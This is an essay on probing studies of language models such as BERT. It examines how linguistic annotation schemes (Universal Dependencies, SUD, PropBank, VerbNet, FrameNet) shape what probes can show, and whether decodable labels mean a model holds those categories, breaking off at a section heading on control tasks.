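# Linguistic annotation schemes as the targets of probing studies: do language models share our categories?

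## What does a probing study test, and where do its labels come from?

Probing tests what information a language model's internal numbers carry about a text. A researcher takes sentences that people have already labelled, say with "noun" or "verb" over each word, runs them through the model, and records the numbers it computes. The researcher then trains a second, much smaller program to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the small program does well on sentences outside its training set, the model's numbers carried the information. Most of these studies concern grammar, and their labels come from linguists, who usually drew them up for another purpose, such as building software that parses sentences.

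### Representations and probes

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, dominates this literature. It is a stack of layers, each of which computes a vector for every word (or piece of a word) from the vectors that the layer below computed for the whole sentence. This vector, an ordered list of numbers, is the word's representation at that layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 768 numbers per word, and the larger has 24 layers with 1,024. BERT learned to compute these numbers by training on 3.3 billion words of English, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. Nobody assigned meanings to the numbers, and neither task uses grammatical labels.

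Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, a survey of research on syntax in language models, write the procedure as two formulas. The model M maps a word x, read in its sentence, to a representation h:

h = M(x)

The probe f then maps the representation to a label y, which it picks from a finite list:

y = f(h)

A common choice for f is a linear classifier. It gives each possible tag k a score, w_k · h + b_k, where w_k is a list of 768 weights and b_k is a constant, and it outputs the tag with the highest score. With 17 possible tags, there are 17 × 768 = 13,056 weights and 17 constants to learn. Training adjusts only these values and keeps the language model's own weights fixed, or "frozen". Otherwise, training on the labels could change the representations to suit the task, and the result would describe the retrained model instead of the one under study.

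The probe needs many labeled examples to learn its weights. For syntax, these usually come from a treebank, a collection of sentences that annotators have marked up with syntactic trees under one annotation scheme. An annotation scheme is a set of labels together with rules for applying them to text (many papers call this a "formalism"). The researcher holds back some of the sentences and measures the probe's accuracy on them. A label counts as decodable if the probe predicts it from the representations better than a stated baseline does. The baseline matters because most words carry the same tag nearly everywhere they occur, so a lookup table from words to tags would score well. Researchers disagree about how much a good score shows beyond decodability.

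### One sentence under several schemes

In the sentence "John gave Mary a book", Universal Dependencies (UD), the annotation scheme used in many current treebanks, labels *John* and *Mary* as proper nouns, *gave* as a verb, *a* as a determiner and *book* as a noun. UD also gives the sentence a dependency tree, in which each word except the root attaches to one other word, its head. The table shows UD's tree beside the one from a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD).

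| Word | Tag | Head | Relation in UD | Relation in SUD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | PROPN | gave | nsubj (nominal subject) | subj |
| gave | VERB | none | root | root |
| Mary | PROPN | gave | iobj (indirect object) | comp:obl |
| a | DET | book | det (determiner) | det |
| book | NOUN | gave | obj (object) | comp:obj |

The labels differ and the shape is the same. That is an accident of the sentence, which has no preposition and no auxiliary verb.

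UD began in 2014 to annotate many languages consistently. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes its second version, which has 17 part-of-speech tags, 37 types of relation and treebanks for 90 languages. To make languages easier to compare, UD uses content words (nouns, verbs and adjectives) as heads as far as possible. English, for example, marks definiteness with a separate word (*the*), Swedish marks it with an ending, and Czech doesn't mark it. If function words stood between the content words in the tree, sentences with the same subject and predicate would get a differently shaped tree in each of these languages. Nivre and colleagues themselves call the dependency status of function words controversial.

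Gerdes, Guillaume and colleagues (2018), in *SUD or Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies*, proposed the other choice. In SUD the head of a phrase is the word that determines where the phrase can occur, so prepositions, auxiliaries, copulas and subordinating conjunctions become heads. The SUD documentation gives the example "Peter talked to Mary". In UD, *Mary* depends on *talked*, and *to* depends on *Mary*. In SUD, *to* depends on *talked*, and *Mary* depends on *to*. The trees differ more when a sentence has more function words. In "John has given a book to Mary", the root is *given* under UD and *has* under SUD, and going by the two sets of rules, five of the seven words (all but *a* and *book*) have a different head, or gain or lose one.

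Neither tree is a mistake. *Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* (2016), a work on parsing, traces the split to Zwicky's 1993 observation that "head" can mean both the word that fixes a phrase's syntactic role and the word that contributes most to its meaning. It uses UD because UD's annotation was the most consistent across languages, and explicitly leaves open which style is right. Practical reasons like this strongly influence which labels experiments use. SUD's designers present it as an alternative to UD rather than a rival, and software can convert between the two with almost no loss.

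Schemes also change over time. The first version of UD attached the *and* in "apples and pears" to *apples*, but the second attaches it to *pears*. A probe that reproduced the first analysis perfectly would now be marked wrong on that word, even with the same model and sentence. Older schemes for English, such as Stanford dependencies and the CoNLL-2009 dependencies, have their own labels and rules for choosing heads. Phrase structure, a different tradition, groups words into nested units instead of linking heads to dependents, so *a book* is a noun phrase inside the verb phrase *gave Mary a book*.

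Semantic roles, which label the part each participant plays in an event, come in even more varieties. *A Matter of Framing* (Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2020) illustrates them with the same sentence and its passive form, "Mary was given a book by John". The subject has changed, but John still gives and Mary still receives. Linguists broadly agree that something stays constant here, but they disagree on how many roles there are, and four schemes each describe the example differently.

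| Scheme | John | Mary | a book |
|---|---|---|---|
| PropBank | Arg0 (giver) | Arg2 (entity given to) | Arg1 (thing given) |
| VerbNet | Agent | Recipient | Theme |
| FrameNet | Donor | Recipient | Theme |
| Semantic proto-roles | probably high ratings for causing the event and choosing to take part | probably high ratings for being sentient and aware | probably high ratings for changing possession and for existing beforehand |

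PropBank, which adds roles to the Penn Treebank's syntactic trees, numbers the participants separately for each sense of each verb, so the same number can mark different roles. According to PropBank's page *Predicate: give*, Arg2 is the recipient when *give* means transfer, but when it means yielding, as in "give to the pressure of his pulling", Arg2 is the pressure. A probe trained to output "Arg2" therefore has to put recipients and the pressure in one class.

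VerbNet sorts verbs into classes by the sentence patterns they allow and uses about 30 roles shared across all classes. VerbNet's *give-13.1* entry requires the Agent and the Recipient to be animate or an organisation and puts no restriction on the Theme. FrameNet starts from types of situation, which it calls frames, and names roles for each one, so a purchase has a Buyer and a Seller, while a gift has a Donor. Its definition of the gift frame, reproduced in PreMOn's *Giving*, requires that the Donor has the Theme first and that afterwards the Recipient has it and the Donor does not.

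The semantic proto-role scheme replaces the single role label with a questionnaire. Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015) chose this design in *Semantic Proto-Roles* because they accepted an argument that the linguist David Dowty made in 1991. He argued that nobody can draw clean boundaries between the roles on a short list, and that the roles on a long list are too specific to support generalisations. The annotator instead rates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely it is that a participant chose to be involved, was aware of being involved, changed possession, and so on. One trusted annotator rated 11 such properties for about 5,000 verb occurrences, and the answers fell into many more combinations than any list of roles provides for.

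The schemes differ in how finely they divide roles, as well as in the names they use. Kuznetsov and Gurevych assembled English data that labels the same participants under three schemes, with 5 distinct role labels in PropBank, 23 in VerbNet and 189 in FrameNet. The schemes' units also do not correspond one to one. The University of Colorado's *give-v; 12 Senses* maps a single sense of *give* to two VerbNet classes, one FrameNet frame and four PropBank entries.

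### Edge probing and the pipeline claim

Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, introduced edge probing, a way to test most of these annotations with one kind of probe. Each annotation becomes a labelled edge, made up of one or two stretches of the sentence and a label. For a role, the two stretches might be *gave* and *Mary* and the label Arg2. The probe receives only the vectors for the words inside the stretches, so any information it uses from the surrounding words must already be in those vectors. It condenses each stretch into one vector, joins the two if there is a pair, and passes the result through a small two-layer network. Because the stretches are supplied, edge probing tests whether the probe can name a relation, but not whether it can find one.

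The labels for the suite's eight tasks come from several sources. Part-of-speech tags, phrase labels, named entity types, semantic roles and coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) come from OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus. Dependencies come from the UD version of the English Web Treebank. Proto-roles come from two other datasets, and relations such as cause and effect come from a 2010 shared task. To measure what context adds, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on the models' context-free word vectors. Four models of the time, including BERT, showed large gains over that baseline on syntactic tasks and comparatively small gains on semantic tasks.

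Then came the claim that made the method famous. Older language software worked as a pipeline, in which one program tagged parts of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later ones found names, assigned roles and resolved coreference. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow the same order. They had two measures. For the first, the probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers,

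h = γ · Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the word's vector at layer ℓ, γ is a scaling constant, and the weights s(ℓ) add up to 1. Training sets the weights along with the rest of the probe. The sum Σ ℓ · s(ℓ) is the mix's centre of gravity, and a higher value means that the probe draws on higher layers. For the second measure they trained a series of probes, the first with access to layer 0 only (the context-free word vectors), the next to layers 0 and 1, and so on up the stack. The gain from adding a layer is

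Δ(ℓ) = Score(ℓ) − Score(ℓ − 1)

and the "expected layer" of a task is the average of the layers from 1 upwards, each weighted by its gain: Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ).

On both measures, part-of-speech tags came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This result was striking in 2019, and people still repeat it, often without the paper's own qualifications. The order is based on averages, and an average can fall on a layer that added nothing to the score. If a score rises by six points at layer 1 and by two more at layer 5, the expected layer is (1 × 6 + 5 × 2) / 8 = 2, even though the score didn't change at layer 2. In the 24-layer BERT, most of the gains fell in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20, so the two measures agree on the order but not on the layers. At layer 0, before any of the 24 layers had been applied, 89%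 of the part-of-speech tags were already correct.

Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes on the lower layers labelled *Toronto* a place. The entity probe switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after the role probe had identified *Toronto* as the thing smoked. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and noted that observing a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

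The labels also limited what the experiment could show. Its tasks came from the pipeline, so it could put the pipeline's stages in order but could not find a stage that nobody had written labels for. The tasks differed in text, set-up and annotation scheme. Kuznetsov and Gurevych noticed that roles and proto-roles seemed to draw on different layers in these results, and pointed out that the datasets or the task design could explain this as easily as the schemes.

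### How reviewers sorted the findings

As results accumulated, reviewers grouped them by the categories of the annotation schemes. *CxGBERT* (2020), a paper on BERT and construction grammar (a theory that builds grammar from pairings of form and meaning), summarises earlier probing work by the property probed, such as part of speech, sentence length, dependency labels and the properties in the edge-probing suite. Kuznetsov and Gurevych's summary runs from surface information in the lower layers to hierarchical and semantic information in the higher ones. Li's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), groups tests of behaviour by grammatical phenomenon, such as agreement, and tests of representations by technique.

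Li also gives the best short defence of the practice. He writes that language models have "no basis in linguistic theories", but general benchmarks saturate quickly, and models often exploit quirks in the data to pass them. Linguists have spent decades working out which sentences are grammatical and how structure relates to meaning, and their descriptions let a researcher control for such shortcuts. This is a good argument for using linguistic categories to design tests, and it holds whether or not the model contains those categories.

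One of the techniques in these reviews, Hewitt and Manning's 2019 structural probe, recovers whole trees. Instead of predicting a label, it learns a transformation of the representations such that the squared distance between two words' transformed vectors matches the number of steps between the words in the tree. In "John gave Mary a book", the target for *John* and *Mary* is 2, because the path runs through *gave*, and the target for *John* and *a* is 3, because the path runs through *gave* and *book*. A companion probe matches the length of each vector to the word's depth in the tree, which is 0 for *gave*, 1 for *book* and 2 for *a*. Neither probe outputs tags, but every target number comes from a tree that somebody drew under some annotation scheme.

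Kulmizev and Nivre wrote that if a study presupposes one way of drawing syntactic trees, its conclusions depend on the assumption that those trees capture the syntax correctly. They asked whether other trees that linguists consider equally valid might be just as decodable from the same model. They thought researchers could keep using scheme-dependent methods, which can yield results that other methods cannot, but should stay critical of them.

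### The field in 2026

*The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review by Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), gives the most complete count of the evidence. From 636 candidates, with a cut-off at the end of July 2025, they kept 337 articles that test the syntactic abilities of Transformer models such as BERT and its successors. Of these, 147 used probes in some form, and 85% of those reported that the probe recovered syntactic information. Graichen and colleagues conclude that the models encode a non-trivial amount of syntactic knowledge, but acknowledge that journals and conferences favour positive results.

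A study counts towards the 85% if it recovered the labels it set out to recover, so the figure doesn't show whether another set of labels would have served equally well. Success rates also hardly varied between grammatical phenomena, although tests of the models' behaviour show that some are clearly harder than others. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as a further sign that probing success alone is a poor measure of how good the models' syntactic representations are, or of whether the models use them.

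The evidence is also narrow, relying heavily on English, which has rather little inflection, and on one family of models from 2018. English is the only language in 69% of the articles and is included in 91%. BERT accounts for 30% of all the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Of the probing-based studies, 56 report which layers syntax is easiest to recover from, most often the middle ones. They mostly describe the information as stronger there, without claiming that it is absent elsewhere. This fits a gradual, overlapping transformation from layer to layer better than a pipeline of separate stages.

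The number of studies of BERT-like models that used probing fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method by Yonatan Belinkov. Graichen and colleagues suggest that researchers had become more aware of its limits. Some of the fall must have other causes, since research on syntax in these models peaked overall in 2022 and attention was moving to models that generate text from left to right. But probing's share of the research also shrank. Graichen and colleagues call for "more explicit theoretical commitments" and note that even the notion of syntactic knowledge varies between studies. They developed their own 11 categories of phenomena from the terms used in the articles they reviewed.

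A probe can output only the kinds of labels it was trained on. A probe trained on UD trees outputs UD trees, and one trained on PropBank roles outputs numbered arguments, however the model itself divides language. The same holds for probes whose labels are "true", "deceptive" or "harmful". When such a probe succeeds, the model may sort language by the categories that people wrote down, or it may sort language in some other way from which those categories can still be recovered.

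## How settled are the categories among linguists?

Two trained annotators who tag the same English text will give most of its words the same part of speech. But since before language models existed, linguists have disputed how to classify the remaining words, what shape syntax trees should have and, more fundamentally, whether a term like "adjective" refers to the same thing in English as in Mandarin.

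### Categories known in advance

Haspelmath (2007), in *Pre-established categories don't exist*, argued that there is no good evidence for a ready-made list of grammatical categories, though such a list would make an unfamiliar language easier for a linguist to describe and for a child to learn. The categories linguists usually use go back to Latin and English grammar, and other languages often don't fit them. Japanese has two classes of adjective-like words, one a little closer to verbs and the other a little closer to nouns. Godoberi, a language of the eastern Caucasus, has a special case for the experiencer of only a handful of verbs.

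Without a list, many questions that linguists have long argued over have no answer. Examples include whether *silver ring* is a phrase or a compound, whether *that* in "the book that I read" is a pronoun or a complementizer (a word that introduces a clause), and whether Mandarin words for properties are adjectives or verbs. Haspelmath calls these questions pointless, though he admits that people found useful evidence while pursuing them. He thinks the rival answers are usually notational variants, which express the same generalisations in different terms.

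He accepts that speakers need categories to produce sentences they have never heard, and that linguists need them to write a grammar. But he adds that linguists need not use the same categories as children. So even a grammar that correctly described every English sentence might not match the categories in speakers' heads, and it would be no better a guide to those in a language model.

If every language has its own categories, it is not obvious how to compare languages. In *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, Haspelmath (2010) answers this by distinguishing two kinds of term. A descriptive category belongs to one language, and linguists identify it by tests that work in that language. A comparative concept is a definition that a researcher creates to compare languages. For example, he defines "dative case" as a marker whose uses include marking the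 recipient of a verb like *give*, when the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative fit this definition. The Nivkh Dative-Accusative does not, despite its name, because it marks the person made to act and never marks recipients. He says that comparative concepts are not psychologically real and cannot be right or wrong, only more or less useful.

UD's tags are an awkward mixture of the two. UD uses the same 17 tags for all languages, which makes them look like comparative concepts. But de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman (2024), in *Function Words in Universal Dependencies*, write that the criteria for separating the tags have to differ between languages. English auxiliaries form questions without *do* ("Must she go?"), and this test puts *can* and *must* in the same class as *be* and *have*. The tests available in another language may not group the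 corresponding verbs together. A probe that finds auxiliaries in two languages may therefore have found classes that share a name but have different boundaries.

Croft, in *Comparative Concepts*, reaches a similar position through philosophy. Some categories, such as motion events, are kinds, whose members share inherent properties wherever and whenever they occur. Croft argues that the class of English adjectives is instead a historical individual, like Latin or the English language itself. Linguists define the class by the slots its members fill in English constructions, so it arises and disappears along with those constructions. Croft compares Guaraní and Avar to show how much the slots can vary. Guaraní uses verbal inflection for the equivalents of both "she ran" and "she is smart". Avar uses it only for "she ran", and uses a copula for "she is smart", "she is a doctor" and "she is in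 the office".

Many generative linguists accept this variation but treat the tests as evidence of an underlying category that languages share. In *Lexical Categories*, Baker defines noun, verb and adjective syntactically and supports the definitions with data from languages on every continent, including Edo, Mohawk and Nahuatl. In the chapter *Lexical categories and the nature of the grammar*, he concludes that all natural languages have essentially the same three-way distinction, although one can easily imagine a grammar without it. Croft objects that linguists don't agree on which tests reveal the underlying category, and calls the practice of picking them "methodological opportunism".

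Frederick Newmeyer, another defender of shared categories, argued that generalisations across languages have to mention grammatical form as well as meaning. Haspelmath accepted the point and allowed for form in his comparative concepts. Reiner (2021), in *Comparative concepts are not a different kind of thing*, argued that these concepts are simply crosslinguistic categories. Her objection has some force. Haspelmath denies that the Russian Dative is an instance of "dative case" because it has many properties that his definition leaves out, but a poodle also has many properties that the definition of "dog" leaves out, and the same is true of the instances of almost any category.

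The dispute remains open, and either outcome would leave probing studies with a problem. If Baker is right, three classes have a firm basis, but UD's other 14 tags still need a separate defence. If Haspelmath is right, the problem mainly affects comparisons between languages. A probe trained on English alone could still target a sound English category, provided that the annotators found one.

### Which word is the head?

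UD's treatment of function words has drawn the most sustained criticism. Its designers defend it with pairs like "The dog will chase the cat from the room" and the Finnish *koira jahtaa kissan huoneesta*. The English sentence has nine words and the Finnish has four, but UD analyzes both as a verb with three dependent nouns, and the five English function words attach to the content words they accompany.

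De Marneffe and colleagues follow the linguist Lucien Tesnière in regarding *from the room* as a single unit spread over three words. They do not claim that *from* is subordinate to *room* in the way that a subject is subordinate to its verb. But a tree has to attach every word to something, so they make the content word the head and give the function words special relation labels, which mark these links as different from ordinary dependencies. They therefore insist that people read the tree together with its labels. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, described in the previous section, does not use the labels. It counts one step from a verb to its subject and one step from a noun to its article, although UD's designers consider these different kinds of link.

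In *The status of function words in dependency grammar*, Timothy Osborne and Kim Gerdes reject UD's analysis of function words, concluding that it has no linguistic support. Under SUD's criterion, prepositions are heads because they determine where a phrase can occur. For example, the verb *rely* accepts *on Mary* but not *to Mary*.

The choice affects whether a language is classed as head-initial or head-final, and how long its dependencies are. *The Status of Function Words in Dependency Grammar* (2024), a later article with the same main title, compares two trees that differ in the position of function words. One has eight dependencies with the head first and two with the head last, and the other has the reverse, so English looks either mostly head-initial or mostly head-final depending on the tree. The average number of words between a head and its dependent is 0.30 in one tree and 1.40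 in the other.

UD also makes exceptions to its rule. In the French *je vais me promener* ("I'm going to go for a walk"), it makes *vais* the root instead of the content verb *promener*, because *vais* has not fully turned into an auxiliary. Grammatical words develop gradually from content words, so at any moment some are partway through the change. De Marneffe and colleagues admit that annotators have to make "a more or less arbitrary decision" in such cases. They add, reasonably, that function words and content words still differ despite the borderline cases.

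### Where does a category end?

Semantic role schemes have a similar problem separating arguments, the participants that a verb calls for, from adjuncts, which add circumstances such as time or place. PropBank lists numbered arguments for each verb and gives other phrases a general modifier label. *In the drawer* is a numbered argument in "She put the letter in the drawer", while *in the garden* is a modifier in "She read the letter in the garden".

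UD mainly separates subjects and objects from everything else in the clause. In "John gave a book to Mary", UD puts *to Mary* in the same class as *on Tuesday*, while PropBank gives it the same argument number as the bare *Mary* in "John gave Mary a book". A probe for arguments would have to learn a different boundary under each scheme.

Tag sets differ in size mainly because people built them for different jobs. UD's 17 tags are coarse so that they can apply to any language, and separate features record properties such as number and tense. The Penn Treebank's 45 tags are for English and include some of this information, with different tags for singular and plural nouns and for past-tense verbs and past participles.

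Traditional grammar has counted eight parts of speech for two thousand years, but the categories on the list have changed. The list Dionysius Thrax made around 100 BCE included the article and the participle, where the school list now has the adjective and the interjection (Manning, *Part-of-speech tagging*, lecture slides). Most current theories of grammar use parts of speech in some form, yet according to Chaves, in *Grammatical alignments and the gradience of lexical categories*, nobody has proposed an objective definition of them.

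### Conventions and mistakes in the treebank

Annotators can't wait for these questions to be settled, so guidelines answer them by rule. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* (2011), Manning examined how the Penn Treebank handles the word *worth*. The tagging manual classified it as a preposition in *worth ten dollars*. The later manual for parse trees mostly classified it as an adjective, and beside the advice on *five dollars worth* somebody had left the comment "Sorry, there ain't no 'right' way for these." Annotators tagged 65 of its 114 occurrences as adjectives, 39 as nouns and 10 as prepositions. Some of that variation is legitimate, since *worth* is a noun in *net worth*. Manning concluded that in the disputed uses it has some properties of adjectives and some of prepositions, and that any single tag is a matter of convenience.

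Most of this doubt is not visible in the treebank. Annotators could give a word two alternative tags when they were unsure, but did so for only 147 words, or 0.01% of the total. An earlier researcher found that for common words such as *about*, the annotator's name was one of the best predictors of the tag.

Measured agreement depends heavily on the procedure. When two people tagged text from scratch in an early experiment, they disagreed on 7.2% of the words. When they corrected the output of an automatic tagger instead, they disagreed on 4.1%, or 3.5% without one difficult text. Manning suspects that some of the improvement came from both people accepting the tagger's choices. A separate project, English Constraint Grammar, reached 99.3% agreement with exhaustive rules, some of which removed hard decisions. Its annotators tag every *-ing* participle before a noun as an adjective. High agreement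 can therefore come from memorised rules as well as from shared judgements.

Taggers of the time matched the treebank on about 97.3% of words. Manning sorted a sample of 100 of the remaining errors into seven classes, splitting unclear cases between two of them.

| What went wrong | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The word never had this tag in the training data | 4.5% | *slash* as a noun |
| The word was not in the training data | 4.5% | *substandard* |
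| Nearby words could plausibly have sufficed | 16.0% | *overnight* as an adverb |
| The answer needed much wider context | 19.5% | *set* in "They set up absurd situations", present or past |
| The context leaves the answer unclear | 12.0% | *discontinued* in "discontinued operations", adjective or participle |
| The guidelines gave no rule and annotators varied | 28.0% | *'30s*, number or plural noun |
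| The treebank's tag was wrong | 15.5% | *hit* in "got hit", tagged as a base form |

The last two rows, where the labels are at fault, make up 43.5% of the errors. Suppose a probe tags 97% of words correctly and its errors divide in the same way. Of its three errors per hundred words, about 1.3 would come from wrong or inconsistent labels, 0.4 from words with no clear answer, and 1.3 from real mistakes. This estimate is rough, because it relies on one person's classification of 100 errors that a different kind of program made on one newspaper's text. It is still a good reason not to attribute the whole gap between 97% and 100% to the language model failing to represent something.

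Faulty labels can also raise a score. Manning wrote a couple of hundred rules that corrected tags using the treebank's own trees. When he applied them to both the training and evaluation texts, accuracy rose from 97.28% to 97.75%. When he applied them to the training text alone, it fell to 97.21%, because the evaluation text still contained the old mistakes. A program trained on inconsistent labels can learn some of the pattern in the inconsistency and score higher as a result. A probe can do this too, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two layers or two models may have nothing to do with grammar.

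When annotation guidelines settle a word's category by rule, the probe learns that rule from its training labels. If it tags every *-ing* word before a noun as an adjective, the model's representations must distinguish those words from other *-ing* words, but this doesn't show that the model groups *running* in "running water" with *cold*. Similarly, if a probe tags *worth* as a preposition where the treebank has "adjective", it is wrong only by the treebank's convention.

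Tichý, Marklová and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* that agreement with reference labels measures conformity to a working definition and cannot by itself establish that the underlying analysis is valid. They also note that two annotators who disagree may both have defensible readings.

### Disputed trees and hierarchical structure

Linguists widely accept that annotation schemes are arbitrary in places, and UD's own designers say so about borderline cases. This arbitrariness is not evidence that sentences have no hierarchical structure. According to Kulmizev and Nivre, the existence of hierarchical structure over and above word order is hardly contested today.

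Linguists consider ambiguity the most obvious evidence that sentences have structure beyond word order. In "old men and women", *old* can describe the men alone or the whole group. The words and their order are the same on both readings, so the difference must lie in how the words combine. Agreement provides similar evidence. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with *keys*, although *cabinet* is closer.

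Theories differ in how they represent this structure, and not all of the differences are notational. Haspelmath's remark about notational variants therefore applies to some pairs of schemes better than to others. UD and SUD come close to being variants, because software converts easily between them. But Kulmizev and Nivre point out that converting from one theoretical framework to another, such as from phrase structure to dependencies, usually relies on rules of thumb and loses information.

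Rival schemes can choose different heads within a phrase and still agree on what the phrase modifies. In "She saw the man with the telescope", UD attaches *telescope* to *saw* if she was using the telescope and to *man* if the man had it. In both cases *with* depends on *telescope*. SUD attaches *with* to *saw* or *man*, and *telescope* depends on *with*. Someone can regard the choice of head inside *with the telescope* as pure convention and still hold that the phrase belongs with the verb on one reading and with the noun on the other.

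## Does a successful probe show that the model has the category?

A researcher whose probe tags unseen text with 97% accuracy could draw any of three conclusions. The weakest is that the tags are decodable from the model's representations. A stronger conclusion is that the tags are salient, meaning that they follow one of the main divisions in the representations, which a method without access to the tags would tend to find. The researcher might also conclude that the model uses this division, so that altering it in the representations would predictably change the model's output.

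Researchers can run a probe without assuming that the model has the category. They need only labels that someone can apply to text, and the probe may fail to predict those labels. As a check, researchers also run the same experiment with randomly assigned tags.

The claim that a model has learned parts of speech means that the model sorts words into nouns, verbs and so on. This requires more than the tags being decodable. If they were merely decodable, along with countless other labellings of the same words, the same evidence would show that the model had learned all of those labellings too. The tags must at least be salient for the claim to describe how the model sorts words.

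Researchers can easily slide from saying that a property is decodable from a model's representations to saying that the model has learned it. According to Belinkov's critique, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), they usually infer from a probe's good performance that the model "has learned information relevant for the property". This wording is fairly careful, since a model could learn information relevant for a property without having learned the property itself. But Kulmizev and Nivre, in one of the field's more cautious papers, go from "decodable" to "i.e. that M learns it" within one sentence when they describe the method.

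*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and similarly separates states that carry information, states that carry it in a format the rest of the system could easily read, and states that the system actually reads. For example, a rat's brain might carry the texture of a maze's walls in a very readable format, even though the texture has no bearing on where the food is. An easily readable format is similar to salience but is a weaker requirement, because one set of vectors can hold many divisions that are all easy to read.

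### Four groups of words

A hypothetical model represents each word by only two numbers, which place it at one of four points, with a quarter of the text at each.

| Words | Example | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Singular nouns | *book* | (1, 1) |
| Plural nouns | *books* | (1, −1) |
| Singular verbs | *sings* | (−1, 1) |
| Plural verbs | *sing* | (−1, −1) |

One linear probe can label every word correctly as "noun" or "verb" using only the first number, and another can assign the rival labels "singular" and "plural" just as accurately using only the second.

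A third labelling pairs opposite corners, separating the words that end in *-s* (*books* and *sings*) from those that do not (*book* and *sing*). A linear probe gives each word the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and labels it by whether the score is positive. The weighted terms cancel for opposite corners, so the two scores in each pair add up to 2b. To label everything correctly, the probe would need positive scores for *book* and *sing* and negative scores for *books* and *sings*, but 2b cannot be both positive and negative. At least one group is therefore mislabelled, and accuracy cannot exceed 75%. The score x₁ + x₂ − 1 reaches 75%, with only *sing* wrong. A nonlinear probe that multiplies x₁ and x₂ gets 1 for *book* and *sing* and −1 for the others, so its accuracy is 100%.

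We can't tell from these accuracies whether the model sorts words by part of speech or by number. A researcher who tested only "noun" and "verb" would report perfect accuracy without learning that the number labels do equally well. The *-s* labels score lower than both of these sets with a linear probe but match them with a nonlinear one, so even the ranking depends partly on the choice of probe.

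A linear probe can fit far more rival schemes on real representations. With two numbers per word, it can produce 14 of the 16 ways to assign two labels to the four corners of a square. With 768 numbers, it can produce every two-way labelling of up to 769 points, unless the points line up in special ways. A real probe must also label words outside its training data, which rules out most arbitrary labellings. But the rival schemes that linguists propose have regularities that a probe can learn.

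The example also shows that a category can be decodable without being salient. If we multiply the first number by 10, *book* moves to (10, 1) and *sing* to (−10, −1). Nouns and verbs are now far apart, while singular and plural words are close together. A method that grouped nearby words would find the nouns and the verbs. A linear probe would still recover both labellings perfectly, so its accuracy would not reflect the change.

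A model can also encode a distinction prominently without using it. If the next layer of this model used only the second number, the division between nouns and verbs would be the most conspicuous feature of the vectors but would affect nothing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports a gap between what probes can decode and what trained models use. Its models judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the researchers built versions of this task in which a chosen property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the answer. Probes still recovered the property reliably.

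### Does the sentence already contain the answer?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that, in one sense, anyone can know before the experiment how much syntax a model's representations contain. They measure what a representation R reveals about a label T by mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the label before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the four-group example, every labelling divides the words into equal halves, so H(T) is 1 bit. The vector determines the label, so H(T | R) is 0. All three labellings therefore score 1 bit, including the one a linear probe couldn't read.

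Researchers cannot calculate H(T | R) directly for real text, but a probe's average loss on enough text cannot fall below it. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the closest bound. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should use the strongest probe they can train, contrary to the usual advice to keep probes simple.

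Their main argument has two steps. Processing a sentence cannot add information about its labels, so BERT's vectors for the sentence S hold at most as much as the sentence:

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

The other step assumes that BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences. This is a mild assumption because there are far more vectors of real numbers than sentences, though it ignores the limited precision of computers. Under this assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vectors. That is also processing, so the sentence holds at most as much information as the vectors do, and the two quantities must be equal.

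The argument applies whether T is UD relations, SUD relations or the number of vowels in the sentence. In each case, BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about T as the words do. If "decodable" means decodable by an unlimited probe, then every scheme that people can apply by reading the sentence is decodable, and we learn nothing about BERT by decoding one.

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The uncertainty about an English word's part-of-speech tag was 3.61 bits before probing. Their probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT's vectors and 0.39 with fastText's, an advantage for BERT of 4.4% of the original uncertainty. BERT did better on part-of-speech tags in only five of the 11 languages, but on dependency relations in all 11, with its largest advantage, 12%, in English.

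BERT also did worse in several languages, by 0.06 bits in Basque for example, which should be impossible if its vectors also identify the word. This happened because a probe with limited training data cannot extract everything the vectors contain. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that ease of extraction needs a definition, which they left to others. They also warned that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if the layer is large enough.

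The argument is sound, but it concerns only how much information is present. An encrypted book holds as much information as the printed one, yet a reader without the key can't use it. It is therefore still worth asking whether a particular kind of probe can read a label, as long as the researcher specifies the kind and explains the choice.

### Control tasks

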